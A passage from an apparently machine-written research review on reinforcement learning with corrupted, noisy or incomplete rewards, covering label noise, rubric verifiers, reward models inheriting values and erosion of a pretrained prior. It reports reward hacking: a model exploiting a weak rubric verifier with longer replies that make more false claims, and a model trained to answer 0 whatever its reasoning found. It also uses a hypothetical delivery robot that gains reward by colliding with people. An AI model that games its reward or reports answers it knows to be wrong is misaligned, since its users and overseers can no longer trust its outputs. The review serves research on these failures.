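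The researchers corrupted the reward by replacing the stored answers to a share of 2,048 training prompts with wrong ones. For each of these prompts, they used the wrong answer that the model gave most often in 96 attempts. They raised the share in steps, to 90% in some cases, and tested the trained models on separate problems with correct answers.

| Model and subject | Up to 30% wrong | 50% wrong | 70% wrong |
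|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, maths and science | Mostly close to clean training | Keeps its gains | Keeps its gains |
| Qwen, graph puzzles | Mostly close to clean training | Worse | Worse |
| Llama, maths and science | Mostly close to clean training | Worse | Worse |

Some Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all of the stored answers were wrong. The researchers attribute this to pretraining. The maths version of Qwen was trained on an extra trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of mathematical text, whereas graph puzzles are rare in pretraining data. Qwen improved despite wrong answers in maths but not on graph puzzles, which suggests that the cause is knowledge from pretraining rather than the Qwen family or the training method.

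Llama's training reward on maths rose almost identically at every level of corruption because the model learned wrong answers about as easily as right ones. A designer who watched only that reward would not have noticed a problem.

The comparison between families has several weaknesses. Only the Llama models had already learned to follow instructions, and in most comparisons the Llama model was larger. Each model also had its own wrong answers and its own training problems, which were chosen so that the model solved them some of the time. A corruption level of 50% may therefore not be the same omission for both families.

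A second experiment avoids most of these problems by changing the prior within one model. Rahman and colleagues started with two copies of the base version of Llama-3.2-3B and further pretrained one on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then fine-tuned each copy on 43,500 problems in two ways, with full worked reasoning or with final solutions only. The table shows the results of training all four models on rewards with 70% wrong answers.

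| Starting model | Solutions only | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama base | No real improvement | No real improvement |
| Llama base with extra maths text | Modest improvement | Largest improvement |

This directly tests a prior at a fixed level of corruption, and the prior made a large difference. To calculate the share of loss it prevented, an experimenter would also have to train the same four models on 2,048 correct answers, since the extra pretraining might help just as much when the answers are correct.

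Rahman and colleagues think the important property is whether a model's reasoning supports its answer. When they trained models on only eight maths problems, Llama came within 1% of its highest reward after 55 steps and gained 10.8 points on a standard test. The maths version of Qwen took 302 steps to come that close to its own highest reward and gained 29.7 points. Another language model judged the replies and found that much less of Llama's reasoning than Qwen's justified its correct answers. This suggests why a model that reasons well might resist wrong labels. The correct answers to many problems share a method, so a model that learns the method earns reward on all of them, but it mostly has to memorise each wrong answer separately.

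These results fit an earlier, disputed finding. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, reported that random or incorrect rewards sometimes improved Qwen's maths as much as correct ones, while techniques that worked on one family of models often failed on others. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, cite a 2026 rebuttal by Zhu and Kang, who argue that noise does hurt performance.

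In all of this work, the prior makes up for a bad reward by supplying reasoning skill, not norms. The results also give little evidence of how well norms would make up for one. Wrong answers to maths problems push the model in a different direction each time, so their effects partly cancel out. A missing collision penalty always pushes in the same direction, because the delivery robot gains by doing the same harmful thing on every crowded street. A prior that withstands thousands of scattered errors could easily still give way to one consistent incentive.

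### Nominal and effective corruption

The share of wrong labels can also differ greatly from the share of the reward that has gone. Plesner and colleagues trained models to write short Python programs, each scored by the fraction of three tests that it passed. They then reversed test results at random with probability p. If r is the true score, the expected score after this noise is

p + (1 − 2p)r.

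The first p is the same for every program, so it can't affect which one scores best. On average, the noise therefore has the same effect as scaling the test term by 1 − 2p, which is an omission size of α = 2p. Noise of 25% removes half of the term, and noise of 50% removes all of it.

The reward also penalized replies without a properly marked block of code, which scored −0.25, and the researchers left this penalty intact. Suppose a model writes a correct program, a wrong program and a reply with no code block. Their true scores are 1, 0 and −0.25. When the noise reverses the test results, the scores become 0, 1 and −0.25. At 50% noise, both programs average 0.5, so the reward doesn't distinguish between them, but both still score higher than the reply with no code block. A model that can already program but often omits the code block could therefore improve a good deal, even though the test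 results provide no information.

The maths experiments may contain a similar leftover signal. Rahman and colleagues had no separate reward for format, but their prompts asked for the final answer in a box. Even when the stored answer was wrong, a reply cut off before giving an answer would presumably earn nothing. Part of Qwen's improvement when trained on corrupted answers might therefore come from learning to finish its replies and box its answers. A control group rewarded only for giving an answer in the right format would show how much.

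Scores in the programming experiment hardly changed until most of the signal was gone. The table gives the results for Qwen3 8B, which passed about 49% of tests before training and 89% after training without noise.

| Noise p | Effective omission α | Loss compared with clean training |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 20% | 0.1 to 0.4 | Within 1 point |
| 25% | 0.5 | 1.4 points |
| 30% | 0.6 | 2.0 points |
| 40% and above | 0.8 and above | Substantial |

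At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so Plesner and colleagues don't claim that such noise is harmless.

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, provide a theory that can produce a curve of this shape. They allow the two kinds of error to differ. If the checker accepts a fraction ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a fraction ρ⁻ of right ones, the signal shrinks by a factor of s = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. Training under GRPO with a KL penalty of strength β then settles at a success rate p that satisfies

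p = 1 / (1 + [(1 − p₀)/p₀] · exp(−s/(βσ))),

where p₀ is the success rate of the base model and σ is the standard deviation of the noisy reward, which itself depends on p. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to σ² to avoid dividing by zero.) They prove that, as long as s is positive, the model ends up better than it started but worse than it would have been with a clean reward. For a model that starts with a success rate of 20%, the formula gives these final rates.

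| Errors of each kind | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68% | Over 99% |
| 20% | 45% | Over 99% |
| 40% | 27% | 94% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% |

With the weaker KL penalty, the curve is almost flat up to 40% noise and then collapses. Stronger optimisation makes this sort of corruption less harmful, which is the opposite of the result for the delivery robot's two paths. This is because correctness is the only reward term here, so enough optimisation will still improve it, however faint the signal becomes. A second term that rewards conflicting behaviour may outweigh a faint signal.

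The pattern of the errors matters as well as their number. Plesner and colleagues compared several patterns at 10% noise. Qwen3 8B reached a best score of 0.891 when they reversed all the results for a group of replies together, close to the 0.900 from clean training, but 0.854 when they reversed each test result separately. GRPO compares replies within a group. Separate errors distort that comparison, while a full reversal inverts it and is outweighed by the groups left intact. They also replaced the tests with language models that predicted the results. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, each from a single run.

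Corrupting one reward term can also damage behaviour that another term rewards. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a model for correct answers and for short ones, then set the length reward to zero for a fixed share of replies, regardless of their length. Doing this to 30% of replies is, on average, an omission of α = 0.3 in the length term. Correctness changed by at most 0.4 points in each of five training setups when 10% of replies were affected, but fell in all five, by 2.1 to 10.2 points, when 30% were. Clean training had raised correctness by 9.9 to 11.7 points, so the worst setup lost nearly all of its gain. Each figure comes from one training run.

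The cause may lie in how these methods combine rewards. Several of them adjust each term's influence according to how much it varies or how far it is from its maximum, and random zeros change both even when the replies stay the same. One of the methods divides each term by its standard deviation within the group before adding the terms. Halving a raw penalty then has no effect, because the division restores its size. A graded experiment with this method therefore has to apply the factor 1 − α to the weight that comes after the division.

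### Qualities that a rubric leaves out

For tasks without a single right answer, such as medical advice, developers often use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for each prompt. A language model called the verifier checks which criteria a reply meets. This can fail because the verifier applies the criteria wrongly or because the rubric omits something that matters. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two faults in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

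The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini as a weak verifier or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of three more capable models from different companies judged the results but was not used in training. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the verifier had just begun to credit and calculated the weighted share that all three panel models rejected.

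| Verifier | Wrongly credited, medicine | Wrongly credited, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Before training, the weak verifier disagreed with the panel's majority on only 17% of medical criteria, which is its nominal error rate on ordinary replies. Training favours replies that earn credit, whether or not they deserve it, so errors made up a much larger share of the credit gained during training. The effective corruption of a reward can therefore grow during training even if the verifier doesn't change.

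Results on HealthBench, an outside test, agree with the panel's verdict. The model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the model trained with the strong verifier kept improving to the end. Larger Qwen models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise in wrongly credited criteria when trained with the weak verifier.

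A stronger verifier did not fix the second fault. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare replies from before and after medical training with the strong verifier. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but the same judges preferred the original model on 78.4% when judging without it. Their ratings without the rubric changed as follows, on a scale from 1 to 7.

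| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The structure of the rubrics may explain this. Criteria that reward a reply for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that check whether a reply is true or free of a fault carried 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. The replies grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

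This result is discouraging for a normative prior. The original model already tended to write fairly short, accurate replies, and the rubrics gave it little direct reason to change. But adding material earned points, and keeping replies short limited how much it could add. Where the rest of the reward favoured the opposite behaviour, it outweighed the model's tendency, as it can outweigh the fixed bonus from a base policy in theory. A habit that loses no points, such as a courteous tone, might survive much better, but the study didn't measure any.

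Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence on the cause as correlational. They trained each configuration once and never varied the balance of the rubrics, which would be the obvious test. They also didn't test a weaker prior for comparison, so the study can't show how much worse the replies would have been without the original model's habits. A graded version would multiply the weight of the second kind of criterion by 1 − α and repeat the training from two base models that differ in how carefully they write. Raising that weight above its present level would be just as informative, because the existing rubrics may already omit such criteria almost entirely.

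### Ability and inclination

A model may know how to behave and still seldom do it. *RuACT* (2026), another study of rubrics, collected 100 medical criteria that an untrained copy of Qwen3-4B had failed to meet in all eight of its attempts. In fresh attempts, the model met them 1.13% of the time. This rose to 3.38% with generic instructions and 91.25% when the prompt stated the criterion.

The model could usually meet a criterion when it was stated but rarely did so otherwise. The change from 1.13% to 91.25% is about 6.8 in log-odds, so by the earlier formula, a reward bonus of 6.8β points would have the same effect as stating the criterion, if the hundred criteria are treated as one. The researchers chose criteria that the model had already failed, so the gap for a typical criterion is smaller.

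A robot trained without a collision penalty must be inclined to avoid hitting people, because nobody reminds it on each street. Most tests of moral knowledge measure ability instead of inclination. Alizadeh and colleagues showed that pretrained models can sort acceptable acts from unacceptable ones, but not that the models would choose the acceptable acts when unacceptable ones earn more reward. An experimenter who picks a base model for its score on such a test could easily pick one with no useful prior.

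The graded experiment can distinguish a lack of ability from a lack of inclination by adding a group of agents whose prompts state the norm at every omission size. If these agents behave well at α = 1 and agents without the reminder don't, the model can follow the norm but isn't inclined to do so unprompted. Adding a sentence to the prompt may then be an easier remedy than more pretraining. If neither group behaves well, either the model hasn't learned what the norm requires or the reward for breaking it is too strong.

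A reward term can be present and still have no direct effect on training. Under GRPO, a criterion adds nothing to the comparison between replies in a group if they all fail it or all meet it. In medical training with Qwen3-4B, all replies in a group failed 25% of the criteria checked and all met another 36%. About three fifths of the rubric therefore had no direct effect, although nothing had been removed from it.

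If no reply ever meets a criterion, deleting it changes nothing, and an experimenter would wrongly conclude that the term is redundant. If every reply meets it, the prior is already supplying the behaviour, so deleting the criterion has no immediate effect. But if another reward term later draws the model away from that behaviour, the criterion would affect training again as soon as some replies failed it, provided it had not been deleted. The harm from deleting it may therefore appear only late in training, which is another reason not to stop early.

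### Values inherited by reward models

So far the prior has come from the agent's own base model, but it can also come from the reward. Developers often train a reward model, a language model that scores replies, on pairs of replies in which people marked the one they preferred. The reward model also starts from a pretrained language model, and Christian and colleagues found that it keeps some of the pretrained model's values.

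In one study, ten leading reward models scored every possible one-token answer to 54 versions of a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", relatively high, while those built on Google's Gemma ranked words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", higher. One developer had trained a reward model of each kind on the same preferences, and the Llama version scored forms of "Freedom" highest while the Gemma version scored forms of "Love" highest.

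To check the cause, the researchers trained their own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed during the first third of training but did not close. On a different dataset, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both the Llama and Gemma models after 100,000. Another research group had trained a pair on more than 630,000 comparisons, using a method that preserves more of the base model, and a striking gap remained.

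This can contaminate the group of agents without a prior. Suppose the delivery robot's training reward has no collision penalty but includes a reward model's general score for good service. If the reward model inherited values that favor other people's welfare, it may give collisions lower scores anyway. The robot without a prior then does less harm than it would if the reward lacked those values, and the measured benefit of the prior shrinks. In the earlier example, the omission caused a loss of 8 points without the prior and 2 with it, so C was 0.75. If the inherited values cut the first loss to 4 and leave the second at 2, C falls to 0.5, although the prior hasn't changed.

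A reward written as explicit rules avoids the problem of inheriting values from a base model. If the task needs a reward model, the experimenter can train two from different base models on the same preferences and run the group without the prior on each. If the two curves differ, at least one of the rewards contains values that nobody chose. The judge that scores the final behaviour should come from a third model family so that it stays independent. The evidence for inheritance is mostly rankings of single words, so it shows that values can pass into a reward, but not how strongly they would affect conduct on a busy street.

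### When training changes the prior

Training on the task reward changes the parameters that hold a pretrained model's norms, so a bad enough reward can alter the prior that was supposed to make up for its flaws.

In an extreme case, Rahman and colleagues removed the stored answers altogether. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and an answer earned 1 point if it agreed with the most common one, so the reward came from the model's own prior. This worked for the maths version of Qwen because its most common answer was often right. Qwen2.5-3B improved for a while on science questions, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, it was answering 0 to unrelated questions, which guaranteed agreement. On a question about dissolving sucrose in water, its written reasoning reached the correct 68.4 grams before it answered 0. The model could still solve the problem, but training had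 stopped it from reporting the result.

The standard settings in these experiments included a KL penalty with β = 0.001. By the formula for the trained policy, a million-to-one preference in the base model for one answer over another then counts for only about 0.014 points, against a reward of 1 for agreement. A penalty this weak leaves the model almost free to maximize the reward.

In a graded experiment, this kind of erosion could look the same as an intact prior that the reward has outweighed. In both cases, behaviour would hold steady at first and then fail as more of the reward is removed. A stronger KL penalty or a smaller reward may help if the prior is intact, but a model that has lost its prior may need retraining.

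One way to tell them apart is to measure the prior again after training, at every omission size. Mahmoud and colleagues devised a measure that could be adapted for this. They had the model write replies with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those replies became when they removed the rubric. A small gap in probability means the model behaves much the same with or without the rubric. In their four main training runs, the gap narrowed as the panel's scores rose, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak verifier, the gap stopped narrowing partway through training, around the time real quality stopped improving, while the verifier's scores kept rising.

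An experimenter could replace the rubric in the prompt with a social norm. If the gap widens as α grows, the model is moving away from what it would do with the norm in its prompt. A small gap is harder to interpret, because a model that ignores the norm even when prompted with it would also show one. The experimenter should therefore check how the model behaves with the norm in its prompt. If stating the norm restores good behaviour, the model can still follow the norm and has lost only the inclination to do so. If it doesn't, the training may have damaged both the ability and the inclination.
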